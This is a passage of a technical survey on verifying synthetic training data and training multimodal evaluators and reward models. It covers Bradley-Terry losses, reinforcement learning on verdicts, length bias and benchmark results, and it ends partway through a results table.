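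For the eigenvalue task, the researchers trained new models on up to 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many examples as the generator was trained on. Without an evaluator, the new models were worse than the generator, but accuracy nearly doubled with a perfect one. The researchers also tested evaluators that accepted every correct answer and some wrong ones. The new models beat the generator when these evaluators accepted roughly half of the wrong answers or fewer.

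Their second experiment was on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that overlapped most with the professional ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the professional summaries. But the selection used the professional summaries for every article, so the result is weaker support for synthetic data than it sounds.

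Without those summaries, choosing an evaluator was harder. Feng and colleagues used a newer model, Llama-3, to select the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selection was about as useful as random selection. Llama-2's own selection worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. The test used only probabilities, and a prompted or trained judge might have done better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a model can select good examples because it can write them.

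### Many rounds with an imperfect evaluator

These experiments ran for a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens over many rounds. In its theory, a model estimates the true coefficients of a linear equation. The evaluator has its own estimate, which may be wrong, and accepts examples that fit that estimate closely enough.

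In one round, filtering reduces random error but introduces the evaluator's bias, so it helps if the bias is small. Over many rounds, the model's estimate moves towards the evaluator's. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between them is at most ρ^(2k) times its starting value (ρ is a constant below 1), plus sampling noise that disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. With an unbiased evaluator, the estimate therefore ends up at the true value. With a slightly biased one, the model improves at first, then stalls or gets worse. A stricter evaluator moves the estimate to its end point faster but doesn't change where that point is.

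Yi and colleagues saw something similar with a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own output that an evaluator rated best. Its final score on a standard measure of image error was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without an evaluator made the images much worse. But the successful evaluator had been trained on the 60,000 real images, and evaluators trained on fewer helped less or made the model worse. Much of the improvement therefore came from the evaluator's knowledge of real digits, which reached the generator through accept-or-reject decisions.

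Even a perfectly accurate evaluator can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, analyse one that accepts every answer within a set distance of the truth. If developers update only some of a model's parameters, tightening this limit can reduce the model's error at first, then increase it because too few examples remain. Strict filtering also tends to select examples the model already fits well, which teach it little. For the same reason, adding some randomness to the generator's answers can help.

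### Is judging easier than answering?

A developer with no outside evaluator can ask the generator to judge its own answers. This should work if checking an answer is easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's answers after filtering minus their average quality before. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the gap for one question is

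pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) − p

or 33 percentage points in the example above. Since a generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement. In the example that is 0.33/0.7, or 47%.

They sampled 128 answers to each question from several families of text models and had a model judge each answer once. The measured gaps were much smaller than in the example. Requiring answers to pass three kinds of check raised accuracy by 3 to 8 points for four sizes of Qwen-2. On mathematics problems, the smallest models generally gained nothing from judging themselves, and the relative gap grew with pre-training compute. When one model judged another, the gap was larger for stronger judges and smaller for stronger generators, whose mistakes are harder to spot.

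The gap also depends on the task. On 3,610 factual questions, it was below one point for every size of Qwen-2, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that never learned a fact can't use it to check an answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to 26% but didn't help the smaller models, even though checking a finished grid takes only a few simple rules.

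Repeating the process stopped helping after two or three rounds of training on self-approved answers, by which point the gap was close to zero for models of every size tested. This supports the idea that lasting improvement needs information from outside the model.

### When the hard part is seeing

Questions about images may be closer to the factual questions than to sudoku. To check whether a toy train has four cars, an evaluator has to count the cars, just as the generator had to.

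In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six vision-language models and five sets of questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers on average, a direct measurement of b. If such a model also accepted every correct answer, filtering would raise the share of correct answers from 30% to only 38%. All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

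Letting a model choose among its own answers can reduce its accuracy. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had six vision-language models solve geometry problems four times and then choose their best solution. VLAA-Thinker-3B's accuracy fell from 44.2% with a single answer to 27.5% with its chosen one, while taking the most common of the four answers gave 46.4%. Four of the six models did better with the most common answer than with their own choice.

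One of three good replies is that a narrower question can make it easier for a model to see what is in an image. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that invented a clock when describing a picture, but correctly answered no when asked whether the picture contained a clock. Jin and colleagues built a method on a similar idea. The model first identifies a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and then decides which answer the evidence supports. This method accepted wrong answers at a rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative that also hid the answer.

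The second reply is to use a different model as the evaluator, since models are most lenient with their own errors. In *When to Rethink* (2026), judges from the InternVL3 family improved the answers of two Qwen models on three benchmarks, and larger judges generally helped more. Jin and colleagues' figures may also be unusually bad because medical images are hard. In a smaller comparison, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points less often on everyday images than on medical ones.

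The third approach is to check the model's description of the image separately from its answer. Many self-training methods keep a worked solution whenever its final answer is correct, but a correct answer can follow from an invented description. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, had the model write a description first. They compared it with the image using a separate image-text matching model and a program that reads text in pictures, and kept only solutions that passed this check and had a correct answer. This improved results by up to 16% over standard self-training.

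The objection is therefore strong against a model that only rechecks its own answer, but weaker against an evaluator with different training or a more specific question. It also applies to using agreement as a substitute for evaluation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research in which models rewarded for consistent answers relied on language patterns and made too little use of the image.

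### Copying the evaluator's mistakes

Developers often train an evaluator on a stronger model's verdicts. Yi and colleagues' result suggests that, over many rounds, the generator moves toward that evaluator's preferences, including the mistaken ones. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that an evaluator relocates collapse, because the model imitates the evaluator instead of itself.

This may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a developer with a weak generator. The digit model improved greatly even though its evaluator was imperfect. Copying a stronger model's judgment becomes a problem mainly when the generator approaches that model's level, because more of the generator's remaining errors are then ones the stronger model also makes.

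The developers of the strongest models have no better model to copy. Song and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive and may offer little help where a model already outperforms people. These developers have to rely on the model's own generation-verification gap or on objective checks, such as running a program. For them, the case for a trained evaluator depends on whether it can detect errors that the generator can't avoid making.

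### Losing variety

An evaluator can also cause the narrowing it should prevent. Suppose 10% of a generator's correct answers take an unusual approach, and the evaluator accepts 80% of ordinary correct answers but only 40% of unusual ones. After one round, unusual answers make up about 5% of the accepted correct ones. If each new model reproduces the accepted mix exactly, their share falls to about 0.3% after five rounds. Every accepted answer in this calculation is correct, so an accuracy test would not reveal the loss.

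Song and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They measured how often at least one of k answers to a question was correct. Over successive rounds of self-improvement, this figure rose for small k but fell for large k. The models had become more reliable on a single attempt but less likely to find a rare correct answer in many attempts. Yi and colleagues likewise found that their evaluator rejected too many of the digit shapes that were hard to generate. They also cite a theoretical result that repeatedly selecting outputs by a reward pushes a model towards producing only the highest-scoring ones.

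Developers can limit the damage. Yi and colleagues selected the best tenth of the images for each digit separately, so that easy digits would not displace hard ones. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes methods that choose a small set of examples with nearly the same effect on training as the full set. These methods protect variety but don't check whether the examples are correct. How much variety is worth keeping depends on how the model will be used. A model that answers each question once loses little if it can no longer produce unusual solutions, but a generator needs them if it has to give an evaluator many different candidates to choose from.

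## How a multimodal model is taught to evaluate

An evaluator usually starts as an ordinary multimodal model that can already answer questions about images. Developers can teach it to judge in three main ways. They can train it to imitate a stronger model's written judgments, train it to give better answers higher scores, or let it reason before each verdict and reward it when the verdict is right. All three methods need examples with a trusted verdict, and much of the work goes into getting these examples.

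### Imitating written judgments

LLaVA-Critic learned by imitation. Xiong and colleagues assembled 46,000 images and about 113,000 samples, and each sample includes a judgment for the model to copy. About 73,000 samples are pointwise and 40,100 are pairwise.

For the pointwise samples, the researchers took questions from eight existing training sets, which include everyday photographs, pictures containing text, and medical images. Most of the answers came from a public collection of responses by 12 models. They then had GPT-4o score each answer and give a reason for the score, following the grading instructions of seven benchmarks that use a GPT model as judge. Where the instructions called for a reference answer, GPT-4o wrote that too.

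The pairwise samples came from sources that already recorded a preference:

| Source of the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V gave the two answers clearly different ratings | 20,000 |
| GPT-4V gave them identical ratings (a tie) | 5,000 |
| People chose between two answers | 9,400 |
| People corrected a model's answer, and the corrected version wins | 5,700 |

People supplied about 38% of the pairwise preferences, but only about 13% of the judgments in the whole dataset. GPT-4o also wrote the reasons for the pairwise samples, after it had been given the preferred answer.

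A pointwise sample is a single sequence containing the image, the question, the answer, any reference answer, the grading criteria, the score and the reason. A pairwise sample has two answers and ends with a preference and a reason. In one sample, the image shows a toy train with four red cars. An answer with the correct count gets 85 points and advice on what else to describe. In the pairwise version, it is preferred to an answer of six.

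Training uses the same next-token loss as pre-training but computes it only on the tokens of the verdict and the reason, so the model learns to write judgments and not the answers that come before them. Xiong and colleagues trained the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision for one epoch (one pass through the data) each, which took only about 3,500 updates of 32 samples.

This loss gives every token equal weight. If a verdict takes one token and the reason takes 80, most of the training signal goes to phrasing the reason as GPT-4o would. In the pairwise samples the preference also comes first, so the trained model picks a winner before it writes an explanation, and the explanation can't improve the choice even if it is accurate.

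In a supplement to the paper, Xiong, Wang and colleagues measured what each part of the data contributed. They compared the 7B model's verdicts with human ones:

| Training data | Correlation with human scores | Accuracy on pairs, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 55.0% |
| Pairwise only | 0.249 | 65.9% |
| Pointwise only | 0.311 | 66.4% |
| Both, without tied pairs | 0.312 | 68.3% |
| Everything | 0.314 | 68.9% |

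Surprisingly, training the model to score single answers improved its pairwise comparisons about as much as training it on pairs did. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of absolute judgments in rankings, which they say leaves the model less to learn from. The pointwise set is also nearly twice as large, which could explain some of the difference. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since an earlier version trained on 53,000 samples had already reached 0.312 and 67.5%.

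### Turning preferences into a number

To build a scalar reward model, developers remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in a small one that outputs a number, r, for each answer. Nobody has to decide what the right number is, because the training data only records which of two answers is better. The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two:

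P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the actual preference:

L = −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.31 when the preferred answer is ahead by 1 and 1.31 when it is behind by 1. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly, and hardly at all on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

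The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 6 and 5 for the two descriptions of the toy train are equivalent to scores of −20 and −21, so a score of 6 doesn't show whether an answer is good. The formula also doesn't account for ties, and developers often leave them out.

*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early open evaluator of this type for text, images and video. A new layer averages the model's internal vectors over all tokens and converts the average into a score. The researchers froze the vision encoder and the connector, and trained only the language model and the new layer. Freezing the encoder is common practice, but training then can't fix any blind spots the encoder has.

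Zang and colleagues also removed pairs in which the preferred answer was much longer. If the preferred answers in the data are usually longer, the evaluator can learn to score long answers higher. To test the effect of removing these pairs, they trained one chat model with the resulting evaluator and another with an evaluator trained without this limit on length. The second chat model's answers averaged 361 tokens, compared with 274 for the first, and it scored higher on all four benchmarks of open-ended conversation. Zang and colleagues still kept the limit, because they concluded that the models judging those benchmarks gave higher scores to long answers and that users would not prefer them.

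Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same loss and computed the score from the vector of the answer's last token. They combined LLaVA-Critic's dataset with two other public collections and about 50,000 comparisons of their own, in which people had judged solutions to science and mathematics problems. After removing duplicates and unclear cases, they trained a preliminary reward model and scored the data with it. Where it gave the preferred answer a low score, or scored the two answers almost equally, GPT-4o wrote a new preferred answer. This makes the difference between the answers clearer, but could also teach the evaluator to favour GPT-4o's style. The final set had about 190,000 comparisons. They trained on the multimodal ones first and added text-only ones in a second stage.

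In one of the paper's examples, two solutions to a geometry problem both reach the correct area, π/4, but the evaluator scores one 5.86 and the other −15.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to rambling. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of about 21 means that practically everyone would prefer the first solution. People surely don't agree that strongly about wordiness, so the implied probability isn't useful, though the ranking may be.

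How much the training improved the model is harder to determine. VL-RewardBench contains 1,250 examples on general questions, hallucinations and reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 49.5% across the three categories when prompted to act as a judge, and that Skywork-VL Reward averaged 69.0%. But Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, measured the untrained model at 66.7% on the same benchmark. Depending on which baseline is right, training added about 20 points or about two. Ties may be one cause of the discrepancy. Zang and colleagues found that prompted models often declare a tie on the general questions, whereas two scalar scores are almost never equal.

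A test of the evaluator's usefulness gives clearer support for training one. Wang and colleagues used several evaluators to select preference data for a model that solves visual mathematics problems. That model's score on the MathVista benchmark rose from 69.2% to 71.2% with data selected by a Qwen model that had not been trained to evaluate, and to 73.5% with data selected by Skywork-VL Reward. In this case, prompting a general model instead of training an evaluator would have produced less than half the gain.

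### Scoring every candidate at once

Scoring answers separately is wasteful when there are many of them, because the model has to process the same image or video again for each answer. It also never has two answers in front of it at the same time. Yang and colleagues address both problems by putting the question and all N answers into one sequence, with a special token between answers. The model processes the sequence once. A small network then converts the vector at the end of each answer into a score, and the loss compares all the scores together:

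L = −ln [exp(r_best) / Σ exp(rᵢ)]

If four answers score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the formula gives the first a 61% probability of being the best. With two answers, the formula is identical to the Bradley-Terry model.

With four answers, scoring them together was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately for video and about twice as fast for images. The speedup is larger for video because the video takes up most of the sequence. However, the order of the answers can matter again. A language model processes text from left to right, so an answer's score can reflect the answers before it but not those after it. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to keep the model from favouring a position.

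How much joint scoring improved accuracy depended on the base model. Yang and colleagues trained joint and separate versions on the same 73,000 samples and tested them on six benchmarks. With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring averaged 64.8% and separate scoring 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the averages were 65.1% and 63.0%, and separate scoring did better on three of the six benchmarks. The full Molmo2 version, trained on 436,000 samples, averaged 71.2% and had the best result on three benchmarks. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, prompted to act as a judge, averaged 69.5%.

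Yang and colleagues then used both kinds of evaluator to train Molmo2-4B itself with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning compares a group of answers to the same question, here four, and favours those that score above the group's average.

| Molmo2-4B | WildVision win rate | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
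| Rewards from separate scoring | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |
| Rewards from joint scoring | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |

The reward rose steadily during training with joint scoring but stayed flat with separate scoring. Yang and colleagues think that direct comparison produces more informative rewards, which makes sense for GRPO because it uses only differences in reward within a group. However, all three benchmarks normally use a model as the judge, and Zang and colleagues' experience with length is a reason to be careful about gains on them. Results on 24 standard benchmarks with short or multiple-choice answers stayed about the same.

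### Rewarding correct verdicts

In the third method, the evaluator writes its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards it if the verdict matches the label. No one has to write a reference explanation for each example. Since the verdict is either "1" or "2", a simple program can compute the reward.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, found that this was harder in practice. They collected 200,000 preferences and had GPT-4o write reasoning for each, with up to three attempts to reach the right verdict. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first learned the format by imitating this reasoning. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on only the examples that GPT-4o had failed at least once, which are harder but may also include more wrong labels. With a standard algorithm called Reinforce++, the model collapsed after about 150 steps and produced garbled text, so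 they made three changes.

One change limits the size of updates. The loss depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, multiplied by an advantage, which is positive for outputs that did better than average and negative for worse ones. Suppose a token's probability has risen from e^−10 (about 0.005%) to e^−0.1 (about 90%) and its advantage is −1. The ratio is e^9.9, so the loss is about 19,930. The algorithm's usual cap does not limit this loss, because the formula uses whichever of the capped and uncapped values gives the higher loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the ratio itself to between 1/1,000 and 1,000.

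Another change is for batches where nearly every verdict is right. The algorithm expresses each reward as a number of standard deviations from the batch average. With 255 correct verdicts and one wrong one, the wrong one is about 16 standard deviations below average and dominates the update. The researchers ignore any example more than three standard deviations from the average, which stabilizes training but, in this example, also discards the only mistake in the batch.

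The remaining problem was that the reasoning sometimes concluded that one answer was better while the verdict named the other. Nothing in the reward discouraged this. Zhang and colleagues had a second model check whether the two agreed, and used this formula:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.5 × consistent) + 0.5 × format

Each term in the reward is 1 or 0. A correct verdict in the right format earns 2 points if the reasoning supports it and 1.5 if it doesn't. A wrong verdict in the right format earns 0.5, whether or not the reasoning supports it. If the consistency bonus didn't require a correct verdict, the model could earn it for a wrong verdict that its reasoning supports.

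Accuracy fell when the researchers removed either of the first two changes, and judgments became unreliable without the consistency check. The finished evaluator, R1-Reward, scored 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, a collection of about 5,000 comparisons, while the best earlier models scored 71.9%. Taking the majority verdict of 15 attempts raised its score to 83.3%. At least one of the 15 attempts was right for nearly every pair, which Zhang and colleagues see as a sign of untapped potential. But because there are only two possible verdicts, 15 coin flips would also include the right verdict 99.997% of the time.

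The gains were smaller on two newer benchmarks that Yang and colleagues released in 2026, in which evaluators pick the best of four answers. R1-Reward picked correctly 58.8% of the time for images, up from 52.5% for the untrained model, and 44.9% for video, up from 44.4%. It had only learned to compare two answers, which may partly explain the smaller gains.

### Learning to judge from text

Reinforcement learning needs many labelled comparisons, and those that involve images are scarce. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, tried to teach most of the skill with text. Their training had three stages:

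1. The model learns the output format from 40,000 text examples, then practises on 400,000 text comparisons, with a reward for correct verdicts.
2. It practises on 20,000 multimodal comparisons in which a caption by GPT-5 replaces each image or video. It also earns a small reward for recognizing the type of task. A distillation step then moves the skill from captions to images. The model judges each captioned example several times, and the researchers keep the most confident judgment that agrees with the majority. The model then learns to produce both the caption and that judgment from the visual input.
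3. It practises on 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench for a model with 8 billion parameters. The baseline is a generative evaluator trained only on the multimodal comparisons.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.6% |
| All three stages | 75.9% |
| Without the text stage | 68.8% |
| Without practice on captions | 74.3% |
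| Without distillation | 73.4% |
| Without the final multimodal stage | 72.6% |

The text stage contributed the most, 7.1 points, although removing it also removed the training on format. Even without the final stage, the model beat the baseline by 6 points. Much of what an evaluator needs, such as knowing what makes an answer relevant or following an argument, therefore seems to have little to do with vision.

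The results by category don't settle how much of the improvement was visual. Text cannot teach a model to notice a fifth car on a toy train, so gains might be smallest on hallucinations, where the evaluator has to check an answer against the image. The 8B model did gain least there, improving by 3.7 points compared with 18.2 on general questions. A 4B model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 15.1 points on hallucinations and 5.8 on general questions.

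### One judge for several tasks

Companies often need an evaluator for several jobs. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) at Meta trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on six yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a picture matches its description, whether it is unsafe, and whether it looks natural. They rewarded the model for giving the correct verdict and for using the right format. They then compared this evaluator, MT-RL-Judge, with one trained on the same tasks to imitate the labels.

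On those six tasks, reinforcement learning had no overall advantage. MT-RL-Judge was the best of all the evaluators tested on only two of them. Its average score works out at 79.7, compared with 79.9 for the imitating judge. (The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "yes" cases and "no" cases.)

The two judges differed much more when Wu and colleagues showed them two pictures at once and asked which was better. Both had previously judged only single pictures.

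| Evaluator | Matching a description | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| Imitation of labels | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| MT-RL-Judge | 60.6 | 82.2 |

Imitation made the model worse than before training, drastically so on safety. Reinforcement learning improved it by 9 points on safety and about 1 on matching. Wu and colleagues conclude that their method teaches the criteria, while imitation makes the model depend on a format. That is plausible, but the judge trained by imitation learned only labels, not reasoning. LLaVA-Critic was trained on written reasons, with 30 templates for its pairwise prompts alone, so it may be less brittle.

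### Choosing between the methods

| | Imitating written judgments | Scalar reward model | Reinforcement learning on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Verdicts with written reasons | Which answer is better | Verdicts, plus some written reasoning to start from |
| Cost of a judgment | Moderate | Low | High |
| What a person can read | A reason, often written after the verdict | Nothing | The reasoning before the verdict |
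| Changing the criteria | Through the prompt, if the format is familiar | Usually through retraining | Through the prompt, with some transfer to new formats |

Training an evaluator of this size takes relatively little computing power. R1-Reward took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. Judging can take far more, because reinforcement learning may require millions of verdicts. When Xiong and colleagues use LLaVA-Critic to rank answers, they have it compare every pair in both orders so that order effects cancel out. Ranking four answers this way takes 12 written judgments. A conventional scalar model needs four short computations, and Yang and colleagues' model needs one. An evaluator that reasons at length uses the most computation, especially if it takes a majority vote.

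It is less clear which method is most accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that a scalar model trained on their 200,000 preferences did much worse than R1-Reward, and worse even than their model from the imitation stage. They think the main reason is that their evaluators compare two answers directly. In the MSRL experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative evaluator on identical multimodal data, and the two scored almost the same. On VL-RewardBench, the scalar evaluator was 0.7 points ahead at the 4B size and 2.3 points behind at 8B. Yang and colleagues' results also fit the idea that direct comparison matters more than written reasoning, since their model compares answers without writing anything.

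A person can check a model's written reasons against the picture, but those reasons aren't always a reliable account of how the model reached its verdict. R1-Reward's reasoning contradicted its verdicts until Zhang and colleagues penalized the contradictions. Their check only established that the reasoning agreed with the verdict, and reasoning that does so can still describe the image wrongly.

A conventional scalar model judges every answer by one fixed standard, learned from its training pairs. *Omni-Reward* (2025) shows that the design doesn't require this. It trained both a scalar and a generative evaluator on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a written criterion. To make the pairs with criteria, GPT-4o was given existing pairs and wrote a user preference that would favour one of the two answers. A short description of a train might win if the user wants brevity,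 and a long one if the user wants detail, so the evaluator has to read the criterion to know which answer should win.

### Training without human labels

All these projects avoided some human labelling. The simplest way is to ask a stronger model, as Xiong and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

Developers can also start from an answer they already trust and find a worse one. Zang and colleagues took questions with good answers from existing training sets and had their own model answer the same questions several times. For mathematics and for tasks with precise instructions, a program compared each attempt with the known solution and marked the failures as rejected answers. For general questions and documents, GPT-4o picked attempts that were worse than the trusted answer.

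A third option is to create the flaw deliberately. Xiong and colleagues describe a method called BPO, in which a model answers questions about distorted images, or a text model inserts errors into an answer. BPO is meant to train generators, but the resulting pairs of good and flawed answers could also train an evaluator. If someone changes "four cars" to "six cars" in a correct description, the changed version must be worse, so no one needs to label it. But artificial errors may differ from the ones models make, so an evaluator could learn to detect the tampering and still miss a natural miscount.

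An evaluator can supply its own labels. In MSRL's distillation step, the model learns from a judgment chosen by majority vote among its own verdicts. This works only if the majority is usually right. Wang and colleagues warn that methods based on a model's confidence or self-checking often spread errors and soon stop improving. In their method, self-labelling is one step between two stages that use outside labels.

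### Video and sound

The same methods work for video, but the results are weaker. Yang and colleagues built a video benchmark from about 94,000 human comparisons of answers by 19 models. Some comparisons contradicted each other, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so the researchers removed preferences until a consistent ranking remained. Their best evaluator picked the top answer out of four 50.7% of the time, compared with 50.1% for GPT-5 and 25% for random guessing.

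Text may also help with video, because labelled video comparisons are especially scarce. In the MSRL experiments, the full training raised the 8B model's accuracy at judging answers about videos from 80.6% to 85.5%. The same evaluator can also judge generated videos by comparing two clips made from the same description. Its accuracy on one such benchmark rose from 68.3% to 81.4%.

Sound has received less attention. Zang and colleagues trained their evaluator on text, images and video, and neither Yang and colleagues nor the MSRL team included audio tasks. *Omni-Reward* aims to cover all media with one evaluator, but many of its training pairs come from existing collections for text and images. An evaluator for speech or music would need comparisons made by someone who has listened to the recordings, because a caption is a poor substitute when the difference is in tone of voice.

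## How well evaluators judge, and whether they look at the image

A trained evaluator should pick the better answer, and when the question is about an image, it should base its choice on what the image shows. Researchers test whether it picks the better answer by giving it pairs of answers for which they already know the better one. They need separate tests for whether it uses the image, because an evaluator can often identify the better answer from the text alone.

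### Three benchmarks and their scores

VL-RewardBench focuses on cases that are hard even for leading models, and some models score far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report 29.6% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 65.8% for GPT-4o and 73.1% for VL-MDR, the reward model they trained.

Small differences on this benchmark mean little. For the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen, Huang and colleagues report an average of 36.9% across the three categories, lower than either of the two conflicting baselines for Skywork-VL Reward (49.5% and 66.7%). The spread among these figures is larger than the gain from most training methods.

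Multimodal RewardBench covers six areas, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models: general correctness, human preference, factual knowledge, reasoning, safety, and short questions about images. The evaluator must choose A or B and can't declare a tie. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which introduced the test, reported top scores of 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, about ten points below R1-Reward's later score. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, left the safety questions out of their tests because the better answer was "Unclear" in every case.

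The successor, Multimodal RewardBench 2, mostly covers generated images. It has 1,000 pairs in each of four parts: images made from a description, edited images, conversations that mix text and images, and reasoning about images. The scores below come from *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), which introduces a trained evaluator of the same name.

| Evaluator | Pictures from text | Edited pictures | Mixed conversations | Reasoning | Average |
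|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1% | 67.3% | 70.5% | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.0% | 59.5% | 57.3% | 57.3% | 58.5% |
| MJ1, trained from the model above | 80.2% | 78.1% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) report in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* that guessing would score 50% and that people score over 90%. The best evaluators are therefore roughly two-thirds of the way from guessing to human level. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

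### Long wrong answers and short right ones

Benchmarks sorted by topic don't show which skill an evaluator lacks, so Chen, Yao and colleagues built M-JudgeBench, which sorts 3,712 pairs of solutions into ten subtasks by the kind of judgment they need. Of these, 1,364 pairs contain a right and a wrong solution of similar length. Another 1,610 also contain one of each, but their lengths differ greatly. In the remaining 738, both solutions reach the correct final answer, but one contains an inserted mistake, such as a misread image, a logical fallacy or a copying error.

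The hardest subtask pairs a correct answer that has no reasoning with a long, well-organized solution that is wrong. The last column of this table is calculated from the other two columns and the size of that subtask, which works out to 960 pairs.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Bare correct answer against long wrong solution | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.8% | 23.3% | 79.2% |
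| GPT-5, with reasoning | 56.6% | 20.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.8% | 2.7% | 67.6% |
| R1-Reward | 44.5% | 5.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.6% | 4.4% | 51.9% |

These evaluators are right much less than half the time, whereas an evaluator with no preference between the two answers would be right half the time. Their habit of trusting the answer with reasoning is understandable, because the answers without reasoning belong to questions that every model writing solutions had failed, so the evaluator often can't know which answer is right.

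Evaluators differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. When both answers contain reasoning, GPT-5 without extended thinking picks a correct long solution over a wrong short one 77% of the time, but a correct short one over a wrong long one only 42% of the time. Qwen3-VL-4B favors shorter solutions by almost the same margin.

Ordinary preference training barely helps with this. Chen, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 142,000 public preference pairs. Its score rose from 63.9% to 77.2% on VL-RewardBench, but only from 50.8% to 53.5% on M-JudgeBench. They then used a search over reasoning steps to produce short and long versions of right and wrong solutions, and paired them in every combination of lengths. Reinforcement learning on data that included these pairs raised the M-JudgeBench score to 62.4%. On pairs of unequal length, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 44.5%, which is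 still below chance.

### Several criteria at once

A single preference label can also hide a conflict between criteria. One description of a toy train might be vivid but mention a station that isn't in the picture, while another is dull but accurate. Which is better depends on whether the user cares more about expressiveness or accuracy.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), whose first author also led *LLaVA-Critic*, is a benchmark built from such cases. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of answers on one criterion at a time, drawn from five for open-ended requests and five for reasoning problems. Three people judged each case, and the researchers kept a verdict only when no two judges directly contradicted each other. They also removed pairs on which three strong models agreed about overall quality. The benchmark contains 1,425 judgments on 425 prompts. For 315 of those prompts,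 at least two criteria favour different answers.

The benchmark uses three measures besides ordinary accuracy. Pluralistic accuracy is the share of prompts on which the evaluator gets every criterion right. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of prompts with a conflict on which the evaluator also names different winners for at least one pair of conflicting criteria. The conflict matching rate is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which it gets both verdicts right. These are results for open-ended requests:

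| Evaluator | Accuracy on one criterion | Every criterion right | Both sides of a conflict right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 32.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 31.4% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 29.8% | 38.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1% | 30.4% | 33.7% |
| R1-Reward | 55.8% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 45.7% | 11.7% | 14.2% |
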